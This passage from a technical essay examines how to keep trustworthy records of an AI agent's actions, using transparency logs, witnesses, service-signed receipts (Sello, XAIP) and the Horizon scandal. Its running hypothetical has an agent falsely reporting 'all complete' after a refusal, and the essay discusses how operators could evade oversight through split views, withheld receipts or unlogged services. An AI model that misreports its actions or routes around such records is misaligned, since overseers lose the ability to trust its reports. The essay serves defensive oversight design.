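An operator could show different people different versions of a log, which is called a split view. Headquarters might see a version in which unit B rejected the restriction, while an investigator sees one in which unit B accepted it. Each version would have its own signed roots, and all inclusion and consistency proofs within it would pass. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could evade their checks this way, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

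The headquarters and the investigator could discover the split by comparing tree heads, but they may never be in contact. Independent witnesses can do the comparison for them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness co-signs a tree head only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. Once a witness has signed the version in which unit B rejected the order, it will refuse to sign the other.

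A signature from one witness is not enough, because the operator could show the two versions to different witnesses. Suppose readers accept a tree head only if *N* of *M* witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting tree heads need 2*N* signatures, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must sign both. If ten of 15 witnesses must sign, the operator would need five dishonest witnesses. If only seven must sign, the operator would need none, because two separate groups of seven honest witnesses could each sign a different version without seeing the other.

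Counting witnesses assumes that they are independent. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small devices held by different custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, runs the network and stakes its reputation on it. A hidden fault in the devices' shared software might affect all 15. The team has published the hardware and software designs so that outsiders can look for such faults.

Witnesses do not read the entries or detect which ones are missing. *Certainly*, an incident report by djeffery on Mozilla's bug tracker, describes a certificate authority whose own audit log lost entries for 5,868 certificates during load tests in April 2026. A witness would have had nothing to compare if those entries had never reached the log.

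### The Trust Asia failure

On 4 November 2020, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer found that a log belonging to the certificate authority Trust Asia had produced two inconsistent signed tree heads. Ayer (2020) published both in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, one for 228,935 entries and the other for 455,962. The log could not produce a valid consistency proof between them. When Ayer's monitor computed the root of the first 228,935 entries it had downloaded, the result differed from the root the log had signed.

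Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, had a separate collection of the log's tree heads. It showed that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier. The log had signed the wrong tree head on 4 November, a third of a second before it signed one for 454,600 entries.

Trust Asia's own alarms had reported server errors, which its engineers attributed to too many database connections. They later found that a test machine had connected to the live system by mistake, and that some entries meant for the live log had gone into a test database. The test system was a copy of the live one, so the software could not tell the two trees apart.

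This explanation doesn't account for why the wrong tree head has a timestamp of 20:21, when Trust Asia's approximate timeline has the test machine going online at 21:40 local time. Whatever the exact sequence, Chrome decided to retire the affected logs because an operator cannot withdraw a tree head once others have it.

The failure was apparently an accident, and the same outsiders saw both tree heads. A dishonest operator would try to show each tree head to different outsiders, so the case is good evidence that consistency proofs work, but it doesn't test whether witnesses can expose a deliberate split view.

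Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four involved inconsistent tree heads, and in six the log had failed to include a certificate it had promised to add. Ayer traces only one of the 23 to a security compromise. Most came from the design of the software, and two probably came from cosmic rays.

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes one of those two, in which a single wrong bit ruined a log of more than 65 million entries. The operator could not repair it, because that would have required finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash. Web users noticed nothing, since their browsers relied on several logs. A headquarters with only one log would not have that protection.

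### A classified or disconnected network

Certificate Transparency relies on outsiders to read the entries, but a headquarters cannot publish its orders. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft that expires in March 2027, proposes a log for private records. The organisation keeps the entries and sends its witnesses a small signed checkpoint at declared intervals. The checkpoint contains the log's size, a commitment to all its entries (much like a root hash), the same two values from the previous checkpoint, and the time. A witness can use a consistency proof to confirm, without seeing any orders, that the new log extends the old one.

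A military version would need witnesses that can operate on the classified network. Mih counts a witness run by the log's own operator as only a replica. Even on separate machines, military witnesses would not be independent if the same administrators could log in to all of them, or if one commander could order them all to sign. An inspector general's office or an allied headquarters would be a better witness.

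Checkpoints could also go to witnesses outside the network, but each checkpoint reveals how many entries the log has. A jump from 200 entries an hour to 2,000 might warn an enemy of an operation. Mih permits dummy entries to hide the real count but does not specify how to add them. The hashes in an inclusion proof can leak information too. An outsider could guess a short record such as "unit A: accepted", hash it and look for a match. The log should therefore add a random value to each record before hashing it.

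Someone with the right clearance still has to read the entries, since Mih's witnesses cannot tell a true record from a false one. Unit B could receive the entries that concern it, with an inclusion proof for each, and compare them with its own message files. But those proofs could not show that unit B had received every entry about it, so at least one auditor would need access to the whole log.

If a ship sends a checkpoint and then keeps radio silence for five days, whoever controls its log could rewrite the entries from those days and still pass the consistency check afterwards, because the check covers only entries made before the silence. Mih therefore treats entries after the last witnessed checkpoint as no stronger than those in an unwitnessed log. A second officer could narrow the gap by copying the latest root into a paper logbook at every watch. The ship would also have to announce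 planned silences in advance so that witnesses did not mistake them for tampering.

A verifier can check a proof offline. A speaker at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source software conference, described Sigsum, a transparency log whose proofs can be checked this way. Before sailing, the ship would need the public keys of the log and its witnesses, and the rule for how many witnesses must sign. AWS's standard checking tool needs a connection to AWS and cannot check downloaded files. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* sets out the steps for customers who want to build their own tool.

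Restoring a log from an old backup can make it inconsistent with tree heads it has already signed. In February 2017, after an AWS outage, the software company Venafi's Certificate Transparency log restarted from an old backup and signed a tree head for 90,161 entries, although it had signed one for 90,167 nearly four hours earlier. Nine monitors received the inconsistent tree head in the two minutes before Venafi stopped the server. In the discussion following *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017), Ben Laurie argued for keeping the log if Venafi could show that no certificate was missing. Ayer replied that monitors would keep raising alarms about the bad tree head because nobody could withdraw it.

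Military units may have to restore computers after damage or a loss of power. Before signing anything new in a restored log, operators should compare the log with its last witnessed checkpoint. If they cannot recover missing entries, they should close the log and start another, with the old log's last witnessed root as its first entry.

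## Receipts signed by the service that receives the call (Sello)

An append-only log protects entries once they are written, but a dishonest author can still write false ones. In the Sello protocol, the service that receives the agent's call writes the record. Juan Figuera proposed Sello in *Notarized Agents*, a draft dated 30 May 2026, for cases where both the agent and its operator may be dishonest.

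Suppose a contractor runs the headquarters' agent on its own computers. The contractor is the operator, and the headquarters, for whom the agent acts, is the owner. The services are the three units' message systems and the drone's control station. The contractor could falsify the agent's logs, the runtime's receipts and those of any gateway it controls. Figuera assumes that the contractor may control everything on its own side, but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key.

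Experiments support using a separate writer to keep records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent write false records in 28 runs, and the software's own hash chain verified every time. They also kept a ledger outside the agents' software. In one set of runs, comparing the records with that ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The researchers' test environment kept the ledger, not the services the agents called, so the result supports a separate writer in general but not Sello in particular.

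### One call to unit B

The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed file that lets it use the units' systems. When it sends the airspace restriction to unit B, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Unit B's system verifies the signature of the token's issuer.
2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt for what it observed.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so that only the headquarters can read it.
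5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It submits the result to a transparency log, which the token normally names.
7. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry.

For a receipt body *b* and an unencrypted header *h*, unit B's system computes:

*c* = Encrypt(*pk*_owner, *b*)

*s* = Sign(*sk*_unit B, (*h*, *c*))

The receipt for the rejected restriction could contain:

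| Field | Content | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key identifier | Shows which service signed | Anyone |
| Token reference | SHA-256 hash of the agent's token | Anyone |
| Log address | The log that holds the receipt | Anyone |
| Agent identifier | A name derived from the token's hash | Owner |
| Action type | "tools/call" | Owner |
| Input and output hashes | Fingerprints of the order and the reply | Owner |
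| Result status | "denied" | Owner |
| Timestamp | The time on unit B's clock | Owner |
| Service-defined fields (optional) | For example, the reason for the refusal | Owner |

Receipts can be kept in a public log because they are encrypted. However, the header still shows how often unit B receives calls from the holder of a particular token, and that could reveal an operation, as a checkpoint's entry count could.

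### The owner's checks

To reconstruct what the agent did, the headquarters hashes the token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that reference. It then checks each entry:

1. The log address in the header matches the log that returned the entry.
2. The inclusion proof leads to a root that witnesses have signed.
3. A registry lists the signing key as unit B's.
4. Unit B's signature verifies.
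5. The owner's private key decrypts the receipt.

The headquarters rejects the receipt if any check fails. It must hash the token exactly as the agent sent it, because a program that reformats the token first will get a different hash and find nothing.

The headquarters therefore needs a copy of every token the agent uses. If the contractor had a second token for unit B's system, the headquarters would not know which reference to search for.

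### Why the owner's key is in the token

Unit B needs the headquarters' public key to encrypt the receipt, but it may have no way to look up who owns an unfamiliar agent. If it asked the agent, the agent could supply the contractor's key, and the headquarters couldn't read the receipts. Sello therefore puts the owner's key inside the token, where the issuer's signature covers it, so the signature check fails if the agent substitutes another key.

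Figuera's list of keys that the adversary lacks omits the issuer's key. A contractor that issued its own tokens could put its own encryption key in one, and the headquarters could then neither find nor read the resulting receipts. The headquarters should issue the tokens itself or give the job to an office that the contractor does not control.

If the headquarters loses its private key, all its past receipts become unreadable, and Sello has no recovery procedure.

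### Why revocation uses the log's clock

Suppose a thief steals unit B's signing key at noon and unit B revokes it at 15:00. At 16:00 the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 11:00. Sello rejects the receipt because the log added it after the key was revoked. The thief cannot choose the time of the log entry unless the log's operator helps. If the headquarters relied on the date in the receipt, it would accept the forgery. Receipts logged before 15:00 remain valid, so unit B can also replace its key routinely without invalidating its earlier receipts.

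Forgeries that reached the log between noon and 15:00 would still pass. The headquarters may use a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so it could miss a new revocation for that long. The rule can also reject a genuine receipt. If unit B were a ship that signed a receipt at 14:00 but could not reach the log until 18:00, the headquarters would have to discard the receipt.

### Size and speed

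Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop that was also doing other work, and used a mock log in the same program instead of the real one.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a signed and encrypted receipt | 467 bytes |
| Median time to create a receipt | 0.45 ms |
| Time within which 99% of receipts were ready | 1.5 ms |
| Median time to verify one receipt | 0.28 ms |
| Projected time to verify 100,000 receipts | 32 s |

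The receipt contains only hashes, so its size does not depend on the length of the order. The last figure is a projection from batches of 1,000. Proofs from a large real log would be longer than the mock log's 253 bytes. Figuera did not measure the network delay.

The service can reply first and submit the receipt in the background, so the agent does not have to wait for the network. The sample production settings in Sello's documentation do this. But if unit B's computer crashes between the reply and the submission, the action may never get a receipt.

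Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured a similar risk in a program that decides whether agents' calls may run. When the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk, crashes in five runs destroyed seven records of decisions that clients had already received, yet every hash chain still passed verification. When the program answered only after the record was on disk, Shaw found no lost decisions in 70 runs with deliberate faults.

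The safer version handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer on a laptop, which should be ample for a headquarters sending orders. Unit B's system could likewise save the signed receipt to its own disk before replying, then submit it to the log when the network was available. If the system crashed after acting but before saving the receipt, that action would still have no receipt.

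### The rejected restriction

A "denied" receipt from unit B would contradict the agent's report of "all complete". The contractor could not forge a "success" receipt without unit B's key, and the log's operator could not delete the entry without leaving evidence. The headquarters could also check that the agent had sent the right coordinates by hashing its own copy of the order and comparing the result with the input hash. If the agent composed the order itself, the headquarters would need a copy from unit B.

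All of this depends on the receipt reaching the headquarters:

| What happened | What the headquarters finds |
|---|---|
| Unit B's rules refused the order | A "denied" receipt |
| Unit B's system failed while processing the order | An "error" receipt |
| The agent never sent the order | Nothing |
| The network lost the order | Nothing |
| The token was invalid | Probably nothing, because unit B could not trust the owner's key in it |
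| Unit B's system crashed before submitting the receipt | Nothing |
| The log's search index omitted the receipt | Nothing, unless the headquarters searches the whole log |

Some schemes produce no receipt for a refusal. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) define a receipt as the receiver's signed statement that it has admitted a message for processing under a named version of its policy. Under this definition, Unit B would issue no receipt for an order it refused. The receiver in their prototype can log a message and then refuse it, and the log entry remains, so the entry does not prove acceptance. For this reason, Alshammari and Bahsi accept only the receiver's signed statement as evidence of receipt, not a log entry or an HTTP status code.

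Sello is better suited to the rejection than to the drone command. Its three result values are "success", "error" and "denied", and none of them means "accepted but not yet done". The control station would probably sign "success" when it accepted the command, while the drone was still in its old orbit. The headquarters should require the station to state in an optional field that the drone has not moved yet, and to issue another receipt when it has.

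### Valid receipts that form an incomplete set

The receipts a search returns can all pass every check while others are missing. In the headquarters example, a log operator could return three of the four receipts and withhold unit B's. The omission could also be accidental. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log for software signatures, and Figuera warns that Rekor's index may not support searches by token reference. The headquarters might also search one log when the receipt is in another.

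An agent that acts through a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most basic limitation.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that better signatures cannot reveal an action that left no record. An agent might send three approved orders, or it might send the same three and an unapproved fourth that leaves no record. An auditor would see identical records in both cases, so no rule for reading them can show which one happened.

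One authentic record can refute a claim about all of an agent's actions, but records can support such a claim only if they would have revealed any violation. Unit B's "denied" receipt is therefore enough for the headquarters to disprove "all complete", but four "success" receipts would not prove that the agent sent no other orders.

### Ways to find the gaps

Figuera suggests that a log could sign a statement that its answer contains every matching entry up to a given log size. A dishonest operator could sign a false statement, but the headquarters could show that it was false if unit B later produced the missing receipt with its inclusion proof. Sello does not yet specify such statements.

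The headquarters could instead download the whole log and search it. At 467 bytes each, ten million receipts would take up about 4.7 gigabytes. The token references are unencrypted, so the search would be simple.

Unit B could also submit each receipt to several logs, and the receipt would then stay hidden only if all of them withheld it. Unit B would have to sign a separate copy for each log, because a receipt's header names only one log and the owner rejects a receipt from any other.

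None of these methods would find a receipt that unit B never submitted. To address this, Figuera sketches "heartbeats", receipts that chosen services would issue every few seconds whether or not the agent had called them. If the heartbeats stopped, the headquarters would know something was wrong, but not whether the contractor had blocked them or a cable had failed. Figuera accepts that an operator could drop the heartbeats and proposes also sending them directly to the owner.

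Regular heartbeats would not reveal that one ordinary receipt was missing, or that the agent had used a service outside the chosen set. If unit B's heartbeat included a running count of the receipts it had issued for the token, the headquarters could compare that count with the number of receipts it held to check for missing ones.

A list of expected actions is simpler. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on checking evaluations of agents, argues that omissions can be detected only by comparison with a set of records that somebody committed to in advance. Before the agent started, the headquarters knew it wanted three messages and one drone movement. If it had recorded that list, it would have noticed a missing receipt from unit B whatever the cause, though the list would not reveal an unplanned fifth action.

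Statistics can sometimes estimate how many actions no log recorded. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method for counting hidden populations. It compares the actions in the logs with those that left a visible trace in the final state of the system:

missing ≈ (logs only × final state only) / both

If 30 actions appear only in the logs, 10 only in the final state and 60 in both, the estimate is 30 × 10 / 60 = 5 actions missing from both. The final state shows 60 of the 90 logged actions, or two thirds. If it also shows two thirds of the unlogged actions, then the 10 it shows are two thirds of 15, and the other 5 are in neither record.

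Theodoro tested this by repeatedly shutting down the programs that carried the logs. On average, 6.8% of actions reached no log. The method's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, but in only 10 when the method used two logs without the final state. Another 23 runs failed checks on timing and equipment. If those runs count as misses, the result no longer clearly meets the study's target of 90%.

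The estimate depends on the logs losing actions at the same rate whether or not those actions are visible in the final state. When a simulation raised the loss rate by a fifth for invisible actions, the range contained the true total only 19% of the time, and the output showed no sign of a problem. The method could therefore help a headquarters with an unreliable network, but not one whose contractor hides particular actions.

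### Services that sign false receipts

Unit B can sign a receipt for something that did not happen. Figuera answers that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt from one would have no matching receipts from the others. This would not help with the restriction to unit B, which involves no other service.

The log does prevent unit B from replacing a receipt later. If unit B accepts the order, logs a "success" receipt and then loses the order, it cannot change that receipt to "denied". Background submission weakens this protection, since unit B could wait to see what happens before submitting anything.

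Unit B could also sign an old event again to make it look as if the agent had sent the order twice. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same service key, token, action type, hashes and timestamp, to the second. A dishonest service could avoid this check by changing the timestamp by one second.

### Two signatures on one record (XAIP)

The draft *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) instead defines a receipt that the agent signs and the "caller" can also sign. The caller is the party that gave the agent the task, here the headquarters' own computer system. Unit B, which received the order, does not sign. XAIP is easier to introduce than Sello because the services do not have to take part.

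The agent sends the record to the caller's signing program, so the caller's key never leaves the caller's system. Before signing, the caller should check that it delegated this task. The caller can refuse to sign, but the receipt is still valid with only the agent's signature.

The signed record includes the tool's name, hashes of the input and result, the time, the duration, and whether the call succeeded. In XAIP, a call succeeds if it meets the agent's own criterion. If the agent counted unit B's rejection as a success, the headquarters' system could sign that unless it checked the result. A call that times out counts as a failure, even though the unit may have received the order.

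xkumakichi states that two signatures tie both parties to the same record but do not show that it is true, and that the parties could collude. If the contractor managed both keys, the second signature would add nothing. XAIP receipts are most useful in a narrower dispute, over whether the headquarters gave the agent a task and what result the agent reported.

Signet, another receipt project, also has the tool server sign its responses with its own key, as Sello does. Figuera describes this feature but doesn't credit Signet with it in a table comparing eight systems. Sello's claim to be different therefore depends more on its other features, such as encryption to the owner and the public log.

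### Receipts as a condition for the next action

The designs so far help someone find a false report afterwards. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that refuses an action until the agent presents receipts for earlier ones. Each tool signs a receipt for its response, and the agent forwards the receipt with its next request to a separate gate. The gate checks the receipt's signature and time, whether it concerns the right resource, and whether it has been used before. The gate can require receipts from several tools, and it refuses the action if any required receipt is missing or fails a check.

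Suppose the drone must not enter the closed airspace until all three units have accepted the restriction. The control station would refuse to move the drone without three "success" receipts, so unit B's rejection would stop the drone despite the agent's claim that everything was complete. The agent would gain nothing by hiding the rejection, because a missing receipt would also stop the drone.

The drawback is that a lost receipt has the same effect as a rejection. If unit B accepted the order but its connection failed, the drone would wait. An officer would need authority to override the gate, and the system should record each override. A valid receipt can also be out of date, because unit B might cancel the restriction after signing the receipt. A short expiry time reduces this risk but causes more unnecessary refusals.

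Sello's receipts would need to change for this use because only the owner can decrypt them. The headquarters could read them and tell the control station to proceed, or the services could encrypt each receipt for a second recipient, which Figuera suggests for regulators but has not built.

### Why a service would issue receipts

Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and says services "wouldn't" issue receipts. The service would do the work for the benefit of the agent's owner, and others could use the receipts as evidence against the service.

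Sello's development has continued, but there is no sign of adoption. Its Python package reached version 0.1.13 on 16 June 2026, and the main package later reached 0.1.15. The documentation names no service that issues receipts in real use. It lists two essential features as future work: checking proofs from the live Rekor log and managing services' identities in production.

The incentives Figuera suggests include that customers might pay more for services that issue receipts and that laws might require receipts. Customers would first have to value the receipts. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events, but according to Zhao and colleagues, these duties start only in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, and the Act does not specify who must write the records that would settle a given claim.

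Payment may be a quicker route, because a service would have a direct reason to issue a receipt if the agent's payment went through only afterwards. *Cedulon* (2026), a draft on agents' spending, lets the party receiving the money sign a hash of what it delivered. XAIP suggests that payment systems could require recent receipts before an agent may pay, and receipts with both signatures for large sums.

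A military headquarters, unlike a company, can order its own units to issue receipts and write the requirement into contracts for new equipment. But like witnesses under one commander, these signers would not be fully independent. The headquarters would have to persuade or pay an outside signer, such as an allied unit or a commercial satellite company, to take part.

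## Official computer records that were wrong (the Post Office Horizon case)

The designs described so far treat a record kept by another party as better evidence than the agent's own account. British courts did something similar in the Horizon case when they accepted the Post Office's computer records and convicted local post office managers who said the records were false.

### Prosecutions based on branch accounts

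In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, had to use it. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the subpostmaster normally had to pay the difference.

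The High Court judge Fraser found in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) that Horizon had no button for disputing its figures. A subpostmaster could ring a helpline, but could not open for the next trading period without completing a statement based on those figures.

Many shortfalls led to prosecutions for offences such as theft and false accounting. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought many of the cases itself. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support.

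A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and Fraser's judgment of 16 December 2019 largely upheld their complaints about Horizon. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. According to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people have received a total of more than £1.2 billion in compensation.

A public inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025 and found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. In July 2026, its chair wrote that the other five volumes were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are waiting for those volumes before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

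### Software faults and remote changes

Fraser found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser described the original version, used until 2010, as "not remotely robust". The online version that replaced it was slightly better, and the one introduced in 2017 was much better.

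One fault occurred when an engineer replaced a counter terminal. The original Horizon stored transactions as numbered messages, with copies on other machines. A new terminal was supposed to copy the old messages before writing new ones, but sometimes it started writing too early. In one case, it had copied messages up to number 660 and numbered its next message 661, although an older message already had that number. Horizon then could not copy the older message because its number was taken.

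In November 2001, three overwritten messages left another branch with a mismatch of £3.27. Fujitsu's *Horizon Integrity* (2012) states that the numbering of records made it possible to detect lost ones, but a check for missing numbers would not have found this loss, because number 661 was still there. Fujitsu's staff recovered the overwritten messages from a second disk.

Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Some of the transactions they inserted would have looked like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted this only after a former employee described it.

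Fujitsu staff used one powerful type of remote access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or roughly once every working day. Fujitsu had no logs of such access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when staff had logged on and off, so nobody could establish how often staff had changed a branch's accounts. Fraser found that remote changes had affected some accounts, but did not rule on the cause of the shortfall in any particular branch.

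### How Fujitsu protected the audit data

Fujitsu kept a separate record, the audit data, for use in investigations and court cases. Jenkins (2015), in *Horizon Online Data Integrity*, describes how the online version protected it:

1. When a user logs on, the counter terminal creates a key pair. It sends the public key to the data centre, which signs the log-on message containing it.
2. At the end of a customer's visit, the terminal puts all the transactions into a "basket", adds the next sequence number and signs the basket.
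3. The data centre checks that the entries in the basket add up to zero, as they should in double-entry bookkeeping. It stores the basket with its signature.
4. Each night, the system copies the baskets into files, checks for missing or repeated sequence numbers, and stores a hash of each file in a separate database.
5. When somebody requests the data, the system checks the hashes, signatures and sequence numbers again.

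Horizon Online thus had most of the protections that the receipt protocols of 2026 propose. It used MD5 and SHA-1, hash functions that cryptographers now consider weak, but stronger ones would not have prevented the false shortfalls.

### A false entry that passes every check

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made, and it is accurate if it matches what happened. In a hypothetical example, a customer deposits £100 in cash into a bank account, but a software fault doubles the amount before the terminal signs the basket. Horizon therefore records a £200 deposit and £200 in cash received.

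| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the entries | Do the two sides of the basket agree? | Passes, because £200 − £200 = 0 |
| Signature | Has anyone changed the basket since the terminal signed it? | Passes |
| Sequence number | Is a number missing or repeated? | Passes |
| File hash | Has anyone changed the file since that night? | Passes |
| Cash count | Does the till hold what Horizon expects? | Fails by £100 |

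Only the cash count reveals a problem, but it does not show whether the money or the record is wrong. Let *r*ᵢ be the change in cash that Horizon records for transaction *i*, *a*ᵢ the amount that really changed hands, and *M* any money that later goes missing. Horizon expects the opening cash plus the sum of the *r*ᵢ. The till holds the opening cash plus the sum of the *a*ᵢ, less *M*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

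shortfall = Σ(*r*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) + *M*

In the example, the shortfall is (£200 − £100) + £0 = £100. If Horizon had recorded the deposit correctly and someone had stolen £100, the shortfall would be (£100 − £100) + £100, which is also £100. Treating every shortfall as missing money means assuming that the first term is zero.

The signature covers only *r*ᵢ, so it cannot be used to separate the two terms. Evidence of *a*ᵢ has to come from outside Horizon, for example from the customer's paying-in slip.

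Signatures are more useful for detecting changes made later. Horizon Online stored the signed baskets separately from the tables it used for branch accounts. If someone at Fujitsu had altered only those tables, recalculating the accounts from the signed baskets could have exposed the change. But Jenkins wrote that Fujitsu had no tools for regenerating branch reports from the audit data, though it could have built them.

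The audit data also left out some signs of connection failures. If the data centre did not respond within 30 seconds, the terminal sent the basket again. Jenkins notes that these timeouts and repeats did not appear in the transaction audit, though they might appear in a separate event log. An investigator with only the audit data could not tell that the connection had failed during a disputed transaction.

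### Errors in the evidence supplied to courts

Fraser considered the audit data the best evidence available and criticised the Post Office for relying on more convenient summaries, known as management data. At the Lepton branch in October 2012, the management data indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's payment of a £76.09 telephone bill. The branch paid the Post Office that amount, but the subpostmaster denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant, and the audit data confirmed the denial.

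The Post Office had to request audit data from Fujitsu, which charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance. Fraser saw some evidence that the charge had discouraged requests, and ruled that cost was no excuse for not requesting the data in a serious dispute.

Fraser also called the audit data "complete and accurate", but evidence given to the inquiry suggests that this was an overstatement. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) describes several failures. In one, the tapes holding the audit data for several days in August 2000 failed at both of Fujitsu's data centres, and a courier then lost one of them. Fujitsu found about two thirds of the missing data on backup tapes from another server, but a gap of nearly 21 hours remained.

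Other errors arose when staff extracted data for the Post Office. In 2003, an operator's mistake left data out of the extracts for a branch at Forest Gate. The Fujitsu analyst who supplied them had stated in evidence for the case that, apart from any filtering, the process presented information "in exactly the same way as the data held in the archive". The Independent reports a later fault in the extraction tool for Horizon Online, which put duplicate transactions into court evidence that nobody could distinguish from real ones.

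In another case, transactions went missing from a branch's accounts in March 2008, and Fujitsu staff put them back remotely a month later. The transactions did not appear in the audit data Fujitsu supplied for the subpostmaster's appeal. According to The Independent, a Fujitsu engineer told the inquiry that the error would very probably have stayed hidden if the subpostmaster had not produced a separate report on giro cheques.

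Patterson could not confirm that an extract alone would have let a subpostmaster tell whether Horizon was working correctly. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests for audit data since November 2002, but has not been able to examine the reliability of every response.

### The presumption that a computer was working

The law made these errors harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party that wanted to use a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, it had concluded that the section served "no useful purpose".

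Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the accused shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the record must prove that the software was working.

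Subpostmasters could rarely produce evidence of faults in Horizon, because Fujitsu held it. One of Fujitsu's support staff wrote in February 2006 that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks", but subpostmasters did not see such notes. Their own transaction logs went back only 42 days, later extended to 60, and they had to print them on till rolls. Even in the civil case, Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 internal notes on known problems only in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

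Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for a statement that Horizon was working, and Fujitsu's staff did give reassuring statements. The analyst in the Forest Gate case reviewed 13 calls from the branch to the helpdesk and stated that none concerned a fault affecting the integrity of the data. *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* (National Technology News) reports the government's warning that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

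The main practical argument for a presumption is that computer evidence is common in prosecutions for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences, and proving in every case that the equipment had worked could overwhelm the courts. This supports a simple procedure in routine cases, but it does not justify the same treatment when a defendant says the record is false and the owner of the computer has the fault reports. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated.

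The government asked for evidence on reform between 21 January and 15 April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". By early December 2026 it had apparently not published one, and the presumption still applied.

The proposed reform would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as a text message or a breathalyser reading. A single receipt from an agent could contain both kinds. A copy of the order sent to unit B looks like a recorded message, while the status "rejected" is a result that unit B's software generated.

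### When an officer disputes the log

Unsigned records would not have helped the subpostmasters, because the same faults would have produced the same false shortfalls and remote changes would have been even harder to detect. At Lepton, the protected record cleared the subpostmaster. The protection did harm when people took it as proof that the records were accurate. In 2001, a Fujitsu director told the Post Office that the archive could show that data had not been changed in storage, and called it the only source fit to present in court.

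A commander could make the same mistake with an agent's log. Suppose a gateway's receipt shows that a watch officer approved moving the drone, and the officer denies it. Under AARM, the gateway signs the approval on the officer's behalf, so a fault in the gateway could attach the wrong name to it. The disagreement is a reason to investigate both the officer's statement and the gateway. Before relying on the receipt, an investigator would need four things that were missing or inadequate in the Horizon cases:

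| Condition | The Horizon cases | The disputed approval |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault history | Fujitsu kept fault reports that subpostmasters did not see | The supplier's fault reports for the version of the gateway in use that day |
| A list of everyone who can write to the record | Many support staff had powerful access, with poor logs | The names of the gateway's administrators and anyone who can use its key, with a log of what they did |
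| Disclosure to the accused | Subpostmasters had limited reports for a few weeks | The full receipts and stored inputs, and access to an expert who can interpret them |
| An independent second record | Some subpostmasters had paper reports that contradicted Horizon | The log of the officer's own terminal, or a recording of the call in which the officer gave the order |

Disclosure is harder when the log is classified and the officer's lawyer or expert has no clearance. Headquarters would have to find an expert with clearance who does not report to the office that runs the gateway.

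The records must also last until the dispute is over. Until 2004, Fujitsu kept audit data for only 18 months. It then extended the period to seven years. When the inquiry asked for the original data behind a spreadsheet used in a 2007 civil judgment against a subpostmaster, Fujitsu no longer had it.

A second record is useful only if it has a separate origin. Horizon's branch reports and its audit data both came from the basket that the terminal sent, so if the terminal recorded £200 instead of £100, the two would agree and both be wrong. Likewise, if the headquarters' status board copies its entries from the gateway, it will show any approval the gateway recorded, whether or not the officer gave it.

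## Records of physical actions by drones, vehicles and weapons

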